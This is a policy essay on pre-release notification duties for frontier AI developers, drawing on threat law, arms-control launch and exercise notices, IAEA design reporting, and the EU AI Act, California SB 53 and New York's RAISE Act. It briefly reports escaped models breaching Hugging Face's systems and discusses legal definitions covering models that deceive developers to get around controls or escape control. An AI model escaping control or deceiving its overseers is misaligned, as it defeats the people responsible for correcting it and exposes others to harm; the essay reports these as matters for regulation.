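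The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this was not enough. Prosecutors must also show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening, though recklessness suffices. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) describes a reckless speaker as one who is aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence and says them anyway. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority reasoned that a test based only on how others understand a statement would also discourage harmless speech, since people would keep quiet for fear that a misunderstanding could put them in prison.

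A court must therefore decide whether the statement conveyed a threat of violence to the person receiving it, and whether the speaker knew of the risk that it would. The Constitution requires at least recklessness, but a legislature can require more. The definition of brandishing, for example, requires a purpose to intimidate.

Two other federal offences cover threats and do not require a gun. Section 1030(a)(7) of title 18 makes it a crime to send a threat to damage a protected computer with the intent to extort money or anything else of value. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and damage includes making data or a system unavailable. The section also covers threats to take information from a computer without permission. Sending the threat completes the crime, even if the computer is never damaged. A first offence carries up to five years in prison.

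Section 2332a covers weapons of mass destruction, which it defines to include bombs as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Threatening to use one without lawful authority can bring a life sentence, even without a demand. The definition does not list AI models. If someone used a model to design a pathogen and then threatened to release the pathogen, the section would apply because of the pathogen, and the model would matter mainly as evidence that the threat was serious.

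### Does announcing a model resemble brandishing a gun?

No judge or legislator who made these laws compared a gun or a warship to an AI model. The comparison is new and has no legal authority, but it can show which features an AI announcement shares with an armed threat.

Two examples are useful here. In the first, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a flaw-finding model that it shared only with selected organisations. In the second, which is invented, a developer writes to a bank that its unreleased model has found a way into the bank's payment system, and that it will lock the system unless the bank signs a five-year contract.

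Section 924(c) requires a real firearm and section 2332a a weapon from its list, so neither covers an AI model. The Charter and the computer-extortion offence are broader because they depend on the harm threatened. There is good reason to prefer the broader approach for AI. Congress can punish the presence of a gun in a robbery regardless of what the robber meant to do with it, because a gun's purpose is obvious. A general-purpose model may be used mostly to draft letters and correct code, and its ability to find flaws is as useful to people who repair software as to those who attack it. A law that treated every model with this ability as a weapon would have covered the access that Anthropic gave software maintainers to protect their users.

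The analogy between armed threats and frontier AI is strongest for the element of display. A person can brandish a gun that nobody sees by making its presence known, and a developer does much the same by describing an unreleased model. Both cases meet the display requirement.

A duty triggered by display would not cover a developer that says nothing about a dangerous model. That developer is in the same position as Bailey with the pistol in his car boot. Congress closed this gap for guns by making possession an offence in some circumstances. METR asks developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and not to build those that their safeguards can't handle, and neither precaution depends on what anyone has told the public.

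Unreleased models also raise the problem of bluffing. A robber with a convincing toy does not violate section 924(c), because the toy isn't a firearm. Someone who threatens to wreck a company's computers without knowing how can still be guilty of computer extortion. The extortion rule suits unreleased models better, because outsiders can rarely check what a model can do, and people threatened with one may have to act before they find out. But a duty triggered by a claim of capability alone, without a threat, would also apply to empty boasts.

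The letter to the bank is intended only to intimidate. Anthropic presented its announcement as a warning, and a commentary published by SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as an act of caution, in which Anthropic tested the model, found that the safeguards for releasing it responsibly did not exist, and kept it from the public. A more suspicious reader might think that Anthropic wanted to impress customers or officials, but that is not intent to intimidate either.

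A recklessness standard would not make Anthropic's announcement a threat, even if Anthropic knew that foreign governments could find it alarming. Under *Counterman*, recklessness matters only if a statement conveyed a threat of violence, and Anthropic's announcement did not say or imply that Anthropic would attack anyone. A rival's fear may still be a good reason for governments to talk to each other.

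**Identifiable victim.** A person who brandishes a gun intends to intimidate a particular person, and Article 2(4) protects a particular state. The bank knows the letter is about its own payment system. Anthropic, by contrast, addressed everyone. The maintainers of the flawed programs were easier to identify, but Anthropic reported the flaws to them so they could fix them. When nobody in particular is under threat, it is unclear whom a legal duty should protect or who should receive a notice.

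Both rules depend on an unlawful underlying act. Section 924(c) requires a crime of violence or drug trafficking, and paragraph 47 requires an illegal use of force. Locking a bank's payment system without permission is a crime whether or not anyone threatens it beforehand. By contrast, Anthropic announced that it would report flaws, give selected organisations access to its model and withhold it from everyone else, all of which was lawful.

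This element is harder to establish in the earlier example of the developer that threatens to publish a flaw in a hospital's software unless the hospital buys its security service. Publishing a flaw is often legal, and it is not obviously the same as damaging a computer, since somebody else would have to use the information. A prosecutor might do better with a general extortion law, because some of these laws cover threats to do otherwise legal things. The demand is mostly what makes the developer's conduct wrong, so a court would have to examine the whole bargain. It would find nothing improper in the flaw or the model's ability to find it.

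Anthropic's announcement therefore has little in common with an armed threat beyond the display itself. A duty for developers that make such announcements might still be justified, but its supporters would need a reason other than that the law already treats a show of weapons this way. They could argue, for example, that early information helps the people who maintain software.

The threat to the bank has every element except a firearm, and Congress has already addressed that difference by making computer extortion a separate offence. The law already applies to explicit demands of this kind, even if the developer hasn't released the model, so a new prohibition for AI developers would mostly duplicate it.

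### Who would have to report a threat?

An authority might still want to hear about the threat to the bank early, but section 924(c), computer extortion law and section 2332a punish people for what they have done and do not require anyone to report a weapon or a threat. International law is similar. The International Court of Justice observed in its nuclear opinion that states have made the use of particular weapons illegal by prohibiting it, and that a state does not otherwise need specific permission to use a weapon.

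A duty to report one's own threats would be hard to enforce. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for having an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have forced him to incriminate himself. American companies don't have the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress could impose a reporting duty on an AI developer. But a developer willing to extort money from a bank would probably be willing to ignore the duty too.

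The law on the use of force includes a duty to notify, but it applies too late to warn anyone about a threat. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that acts in self-defence must immediately report to the Security Council the measures it has taken.

A set of promises from April 1995 comes closer. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to refer the matter to the Security Council immediately if anyone used nuclear weapons, or threatened to use them, against a non-nuclear state that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A threat alone is enough to trigger the promise, and reporting doesn't depend only on the state that made the threat, because all five powers promised to do it. Under a comparable rule for AI, the bank, or an outside evaluator that had learned of the letter, would have to notify an authority. Both would have more reason to comply than the developer, and the bank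 would already have the evidence.

None of these laws requires a state to give others advance notice of an act that threatens nobody, such as a missile test over the open sea. States that wanted such notice had to negotiate separate agreements.

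## Why do arms agreements require notice of acts that harm nobody?

A missile test over empty ocean hurts nobody, and international law generally allows it. But another government might see the missile rise and think it is under attack. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) describe one such mistake in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

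Advance notice of harmless tests makes an attack easier to pick out. Suppose a country's radar detects 101 launches by a rival during a tense period, 100 tests and one attack. Without notices, each launch has about a 1% chance of being the attack. Now suppose the rival announces 95 of the tests in advance but not the attack. The radar crews can relax about those 95, and each of the other six launches has about a 17% chance of being the attack. A forgotten notice therefore makes a harmless test look more alarming than it would have with no agreement, so the system works well only if states almost always send their notices.

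An attacker could announce its attack as a test. Missile notices make this difficult because they usually include the area where the missile is expected to land, and a radar crew can compare that with the missile's course within minutes.

A state that receives notice of a launch can't veto it. Neither state has to decide whether the launch is lawful, whereas a court applying the UN Charter's ban on threats of force would.

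### Military exercises in Europe

An army preparing for an exercise does many of the same things as an army preparing to invade. Both call up units, move tanks by rail and stockpile fuel. The Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, is meant to help neighbours tell preparations for an exercise from preparations for an invasion. It is an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States.

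A state must notify all other participating states at least 42 days before a large military exercise. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), this duty applies to exercises with at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. The state must also invite observers if at least 13,000 troops take part. The first version of this commitment, in 1975, set a notice period of only 21 days and covered only manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops.

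The Vienna Document mostly leaves out naval and air forces, unless they land troops. For snap exercises, which test whether soldiers can respond without warning, a government has to notify the others only when the troops start moving. States may volunteer more than the document requires, as Belarus did for a snap exercise in February 2025, according to *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA.

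The thresholds apply to troops in the same exercise under a single operational command, so a government can stay below them by running several smaller exercises at the same time. Western governments have accused Russia of doing this. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the number that requires observers. NATO members believed the true number, including related exercises elsewhere, was several times higher.

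A threshold can also give false reassurance. In early 2022 Russia's ambassador to Belarus, Boris Gryzlov, said that Russian troops arriving there for an exercise were within the Vienna Document's limit and that there was "nothing to worry about" (*Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*, The National Interest). Within weeks Russian forces invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. Even if Gryzlov was right about the limit, being within it meant only that Russia did not have to announce the exercise, and gave no indication of what the troops would do next.

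The Vienna Document lets a state that is worried about unusual military activity ask for an explanation and then call a meeting. The Arms Control Association notes that several states tried this in April and December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine. The agreement is only politically binding, so they could not take Russia to court for a poor answer. Notification can correct a mistaken fear of attack, but these states were right to be afraid.

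Governments have also found the thresholds hard to change. In 2012 members of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly considered a resolution to lower them, as the assembly reported in *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). That year governments agreed only to encourage voluntary notice of the most significant exercises below the thresholds. Russia proposed updating the document several times before 2014, but NATO members were not interested. By the time they were willing, Russia refused.

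### Missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union at first required notice of only some missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of State's notes to the 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles). From 1971, each country had to announce a launch only if the missile would leave its territory in the direction of the other. Under a 1972 agreement, they also warned ships and aircraft to avoid certain areas, but they didn't have to say that the hazard was a missile. A 1979 treaty that never came into force would have exempted single launches within a country's own territory from notice.

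The 1988 agreement removed these distinctions. Each country must announce every launch of either kind of missile at least 24 hours in advance, wherever the missile is heading. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area, and it goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in Washington and Moscow. It remains valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation, or a postponement within those four days. For a submarine launch, the sender may give the launch area as just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret.

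These notices don't include how well the missile works. A later treaty, START I, required both countries to share the technical data that a missile transmits in flight, but those provisions lapsed in 2009. In 2000 the two governments planned a joint centre in Moscow to share data from their early-warning systems. They never opened it, because they disagreed about funding, legal liability and American missile defences.

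The 1988 agreement, by contrast, is still in force. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption, and Russia claims that it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. The researchers conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than intrusive ones. Their evidence of compliance is limited, since the records are largely confidential and their finding rests partly on the absence of accusations.

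In 2024 Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice made Washington less likely to mistake the launch for an attack on the United States or its allies, but it did nothing to protect the people of Dnipro.

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to about 150 states. They promise to notify one another before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket, and to give its general type, launch area, direction and planned launch period. The code sets no minimum notice period. China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have not joined, and the code does not cover cruise missiles. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the code has no way to verify what states declare. Russia stopped sending notices under the code in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. In 2010, the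 United States began encouraging Russia to resume.

India and Pakistan's own agreement requires at least 72 hours' notice before the five-day period in which either plans to test a ballistic missile. It too leaves out cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. An agreement that covered cruise missiles would not have produced a warning, because nobody can give advance notice of an accident. India could have used its hotlines to Pakistan straight away, but it acknowledged the launch only two days later. Likewise, OpenAI had not planned its models' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, so only a duty to report incidents quickly could have covered it.

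### Reporting a nuclear plant when the state decides to build it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It needs to know how a plant will work so that it can plan its inspections. Code 3.1, a provision in the detailed arrangements between the agency and each state, sets when the state must send this information.

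Under the original 1976 version, a state normally had to send the plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. By then the plant might be almost finished. The IAEA introduced a modified version in 1992, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. It requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises construction, and to add details as the design develops. The state sends this information to the agency in confidence, not to its rivals.

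This is the closest parallel in arms control to moving an AI duty from release to an earlier decision. A duty that begins at release resembles the 1976 rule, because the developer reports when the model is complete and employees may have used it for months. Under a rule like the modified code, a developer would notify an authority when it decided to train a new frontier model. The authority could then find evaluators and agree on tests before the model existed. The developer could not yet describe the model's abilities, but the first notice would need to contain only its plans, and test results would follow.

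Draft nuclear regulations from the UK government (2026) apply the same idea to an existing plant that changes its purpose or type. The operator must give the regulator preliminary information as soon as it decides on the change, the final design at least 200 days before the work starts, and later the design as built. For AI, the comparable event would be a developer deciding to move a model from research into everyday internal use. If the duty arose when the developer made that decision, the developer would have to report it even if the change itself happened gradually.

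Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how the choice of trigger can determine whether notice is early or late. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the 1976 version because its parliament had not ratified the change. The agency replied that a state can't alter such an arrangement on its own. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant under construction near Qom. Iran could call this notice early under the 1976 rule because no nuclear material had arrived. Under the modified rule, the notice was about two years late, based on Iran's own account of when it had decided to build the plant.

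The dispute has continued. FDD, a Washington policy institute critical of Iran's government, reported in *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024) that the IAEA had found Iran in breach again, this time for breaking ground on a power reactor, the IR-360, without first reporting its decision to build it.

Breaking ground proved that Iran had already decided to build. An AI developer may decide to train a model without leaving any such evidence. A new data centre is visible from the air, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its processors are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A nuclear engineer can also estimate from a plant's design how much material it could produce, but a training plan gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

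### Notifying a legislature about military AI

Governments might also owe notice to their own parliaments. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose this duty for AI systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one. It would cover offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure but exempt purely defensive tools. Within 72 hours of authorising a deployment, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified material. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects and confirm that officials had assessed whether the operation was proportionate.

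The committee could hear of an operation after it had begun, and the government would not need the committee's approval. The proposal is meant to make the government answerable for its decisions. To discourage empty paperwork, the committee could question the officials who had reviewed the deployment, in closed session. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of whether this would work.

American law requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain military operations to kill or capture particular people, but only a quarterly briefing on offensive cyber operations. Malik and colleagues would replace that briefing with notice of each deployment. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the intelligence committees of the U.S. Congress, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give committees access to secrets often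 bar them from looking at operations in progress. Canada, which was not one of the six, has a milder rule. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

Malik and colleagues admit a more basic weakness. As they first describe the duty, it begins only after the government has established internally who is responsible for the system's actions, so a government that never does this never has to notify anyone. They would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation of the operation. That is an improvement, because somebody has to authorise an operation before it can go ahead. But an official would still have to classify the system as offensive and as a possible danger to civilians, and a government that wanted to avoid giving notice could call it defensive.

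The same problem arises with developers. If a duty begins when a company finds that its model has crossed a capability threshold, the company can delay the finding by testing late or not very hard. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, then confirmed 25 days later that it had. A duty triggered by the confirmation would have started 25 days later than one triggered by the first statement.

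### Counting missiles and testing models

The Vienna Document and the missile agreements work as well as they do because other states can count tanks and watch launches, so they have a good chance of detecting an activity that should have been announced. Nobody outside a company can see a model's capabilities in the same way. Even the company has to test for them, and a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. The computing power used in training is easier to measure but an imperfect guide to ability. A threshold based on it could go out of date as training methods improve, and developers might try to stay below it by dividing training into smaller runs, much as armies have divided exercises.

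A training run also differs from a rocket because no foreign officer sees it on a screen and has minutes to decide what it means. Early notice of training would mainly give an authority time to prepare, as Code 3.1 does. An AI agent that probes another organisation's computers during a test is closer to the Norwegian rocket, because the people defending those computers may think they are under attack. A developer planning such a test could give the defenders the date and the network addresses it will use, so that they could check the traffic against the notice.

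States send launch notices partly because they want to receive them. A developer that notifies its government gets no comparable notice in return, so a law would probably have to rely on penalties. Penalties would deter a dishonest developer only if the government could discover that it had failed to give notice, whether through inspections, records of computing use or employees willing to report it.

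## Which AI laws impose duties before a model is released?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and this notice can be due before training ends. California's main reporting duty begins at release, but developers there must also report on risks from internal use and on serious incidents. New York has enacted a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the EU nor California requires a report merely because a developer has announced or demonstrated a model.

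### Notice to the European Commission

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

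*Article 52* of the Act, in the European Commission's official text, requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this article.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 processors that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and pass 10²⁵ in just under three days (250,000 seconds). A developer that plans to train on these machines for three months knows before it starts that the model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the early deadline in the same way, saying that developers can foresee the result because they have to allocate computing power in advance. The two-week deadline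 could therefore pass before training begins.

Like the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, Article 52 can require notice at the planning stage. The developer must show that the model meets the condition but can do this by calculating computing power, so it doesn't have to state in the notice whether the model will be good at breaking into computers.

A model also meets the condition if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that trained a frontier model efficiently enough to stay below the 10²⁵ computing threshold could still have to send a notice once it knew how capable the model was. But a developer that has already sent its notice doesn't have to send another under Article 52 when it finds a particular dangerous ability.

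The developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if it learns of the model without receiving a notice. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, so a private notice may eventually lead to public disclosure that the model exists.

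### Does the research exemption cancel the notice?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model or system on the market or puts it into service (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). Read literally, these provisions exempt the training runs that Article 52 requires developers to report.

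A literal reading, under which duties apply only once a model is released, would leave part of Article 52 with almost no effect. Developers train models before releasing them, so by release they can already tell whether a model has met the computing threshold. A duty that begins when the developer learns that a model *will* meet the threshold makes sense only if it can apply before release.

The European Commission prefers the earlier date. Its *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk". Its guidelines start a developer's obligations at the pre-training run, the first and usually the largest stage of training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will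 base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's reading is most convincing for a developer that intends to sell its model in the EU. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own staff has a better argument against notifying, because the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Whether the Act covers this developer depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

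### When employees use the model

Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". This is the strongest textual support for applying the Act to internal deployment, but the definition covers AI systems, and the systemic-risk duties apply to models.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, and Kwon and Casper describe how the Act's duties for models might apply before release. For example, a developer might connect an unreleased model to its private code and let engineers in Paris use it every day. On their reading, the model and its connections form an AI system, and the developer puts that system into service for its own use in the EU by giving it to its engineers. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, then treats the model as if the developer had placed it on the market, so the duties for models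 would apply.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a model that helps to design its successor is product development, though a company might claim it is a research tool, and that the exemption is for things like models built to study safety. Recital 25 supports their reading, because it keeps other AI systems within the Act even when somebody uses them for research.

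Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, reads these provisions as a consistent rule that exempts testing before internal deployment and tools made only for science, but covers ordinary internal use. This is probably the best reading, but it depends on Recital 97, and a recital can guide a court's interpretation without creating a duty by itself. Pistillo himself calls the question open, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested.

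Where the employees work also matters. If they were in San Francisco, the developer would not be using the system "in the Union". The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but a developer could dispute whether code written by an internal model counts as such output when it is part of a product sold there.

### What the EU requires once a model is covered

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from development as well as from release or use. Mishcon de Reya notes that they must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

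Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Those who sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to proceed with its development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. A signatory that found an alarming ability halfway through training might therefore have to stop. This limit applies before release and doesn't depend on what the developer has told anyone.

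The Code weakens this limit by letting each signatory define its own risk tiers and its own standard for acceptable risk. The Commission also has little information before release with which to check a signatory's judgment. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories owe it a detailed model report, including test results, only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the developer's procedures, and reports if something goes wrong.

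According to the European Commission, it has had the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, only since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### California's definition of deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The processors in the earlier example would take about 29 days to reach California's threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The company doesn't have to tell the state that training has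 begun.

Under the California Legislature's definition, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count, so a developer can let Apollo Research test a model for dangerous behaviour without deploying it. Letting a bank use the model to find flaws in the bank's own software counts as deployment, even if the public has no access. A trial in which the bank both repairs its software and reports on the model's performance is harder to classify, which matters for restricted releases such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

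A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Because the developer may publish the report on the day of release, it might not give anyone time to prepare.

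### Turning a company's own promises into duties

California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects the weights of unreleased models, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company.

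This can make a voluntary limit legally binding. If a company's framework promises to pause internal work on a model that crosses a capability threshold, continuing that work would break the law. However, the company rather than the state chooses the threshold and the precaution, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" limits what the framework must cover. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or certain harmful acts, including cyberattacks, by a model without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human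 hacker do $2 billion of damage may therefore fall outside the definition, because a person was directing it.

### Reports on internal use and on incidents

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

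Quarterly summaries work better for reporting slow changes in how a company uses its models than for reporting a sudden discovery. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, long enough for two summaries. But OpenAI's two statements about Astra and the Critical threshold came 25 days apart, so both could have fallen between one summary and the next.

Whether or not a model has been released, its developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

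However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

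A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights until somebody was hurt, although theft was the first of the dangers that led METR to ask for precautions before release. Similarly, if escaped models break into another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face breach, but injure nobody and do far less than $1 billion of damage, their developer has to report it only if the models also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The EU's rules are broader. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories of the Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

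The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts the reports from California's public records law. It lets state officials share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the officials must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

### A rule that does apply to announcements

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban doesn't mention deployment, so it can apply to what a developer says about an unreleased model.

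A company would probably break the law if it told investors that its unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent when its own tests showed that the model could not. It would also break the law if its tests showed that the model could do this and it claimed the model was harmless. The ban therefore covers both false claims of danger and false assurances of safety. A duty to report every announcement would not, by itself, prevent either.

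SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover silence or boasts about a model's mathematical ability. A company that has never started training a frontier model can also bluff without violating the ban, because it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, though fraud laws may apply.

The penalties are modest. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation for large developers, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Employees who assess or manage safety risks can also sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

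### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law, according to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis. Large developers must send confidential quarterly summaries, and their public transparency reports are tied to release.

Kwon and Casper found two ways in which New York's law gets information to the authorities earlier than California's. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. Because the requirement covers development, it applies before training begins. However, the statement identifies the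 company but not its models or what they can do. A developer could also avoid the duty by keeping its work out of the state, since the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's act comparable to California's.

Illinois has a framework of its own, Senate Bill 315, which also follows the Californian approach.

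### Federal duties, past and proposed

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty that began before training. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing or intended to develop certain very powerful models. The reports covered training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

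In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part, whether or not they had released anything. Officials could ask for a model's code, training data and weights, and would learn far more from these than from a California summary. But Kwon and Casper point out that a company that refused to cooperate could avoid the bill's main sanction by keeping its model internal. That sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

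A later bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows California more closely. Its July 2026 text defines "deploy" almost exactly as SB 53 does and exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. If Congress passed it with this definition, any duty tied to deployment would still begin when outsiders started to use the model.

### How the laws treat each event

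The table shows how these rules apply to events that might happen before a model's general release. The columns for New York and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act are based on Kwon and Casper's analysis.

| Event | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold crossed | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | No notice found; the company is already a frontier developer | Large developers file a statement before developing the model | Supply code, data and weights if officials ask |
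| Dangerous capability found | Code signatories continue only if they judge the risk acceptable | Large developers follow their own published framework | No separate notice found | None found |
| Internal deployment | Disputed; probably covered if employees in the EU use the system | Large developers review risks before extensive use and send summaries, usually every three months | Much the same as California | Supply materials if officials ask; no ban on internal use |
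| Announcement | None found | No report, but no false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | None found | None found |
| Demonstration | None found | Same as for an announcement | None found | None found |
| Restricted release | Duties for models probably apply if the recipients are in the EU | Publish a transparency report by the day of release, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation | Publish a transparency report | Comply with the evaluation programme first |
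| Shutdown threat | None found | None found | None found | None found |

A developer may already have legal duties when it announces a model, regardless of the entries for announcements and demonstrations. By the time it has results to show, it has usually crossed a training threshold, and its staff may be using the model. In the EU, it may also have sent its notice. A separate duty for announcements would add the most where earlier duties are missing or weak, such as when a developer in California discovers a dangerous ability soon after sending its quarterly summary.

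SB 53 mentions extortion only as something a model might do without meaningful human oversight. The provision doesn't cover a company that threatens to cut off a hospital's access, because the company itself makes that decision.

Governments are largely exempt from these rules. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's law excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. An army that demonstrated a new AI system to frighten a rival would not have to report the demonstration to either authority.

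### Kwon and Casper's gaps, ten months later

Kwon and Casper found three general gaps in how these laws deal with internal deployment. One is that it is unclear what the laws cover. California and New York both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively", but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. A developer that gave a model to 50 engineers could plausibly argue the review was not yet due.

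The laws also require developers to assess a model at particular moments, although it may change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, including by connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change seemed important enough to report. The EU's Code requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to more tools. This handles continuous change better than a fixed schedule does, but the developer decides which changes are material.

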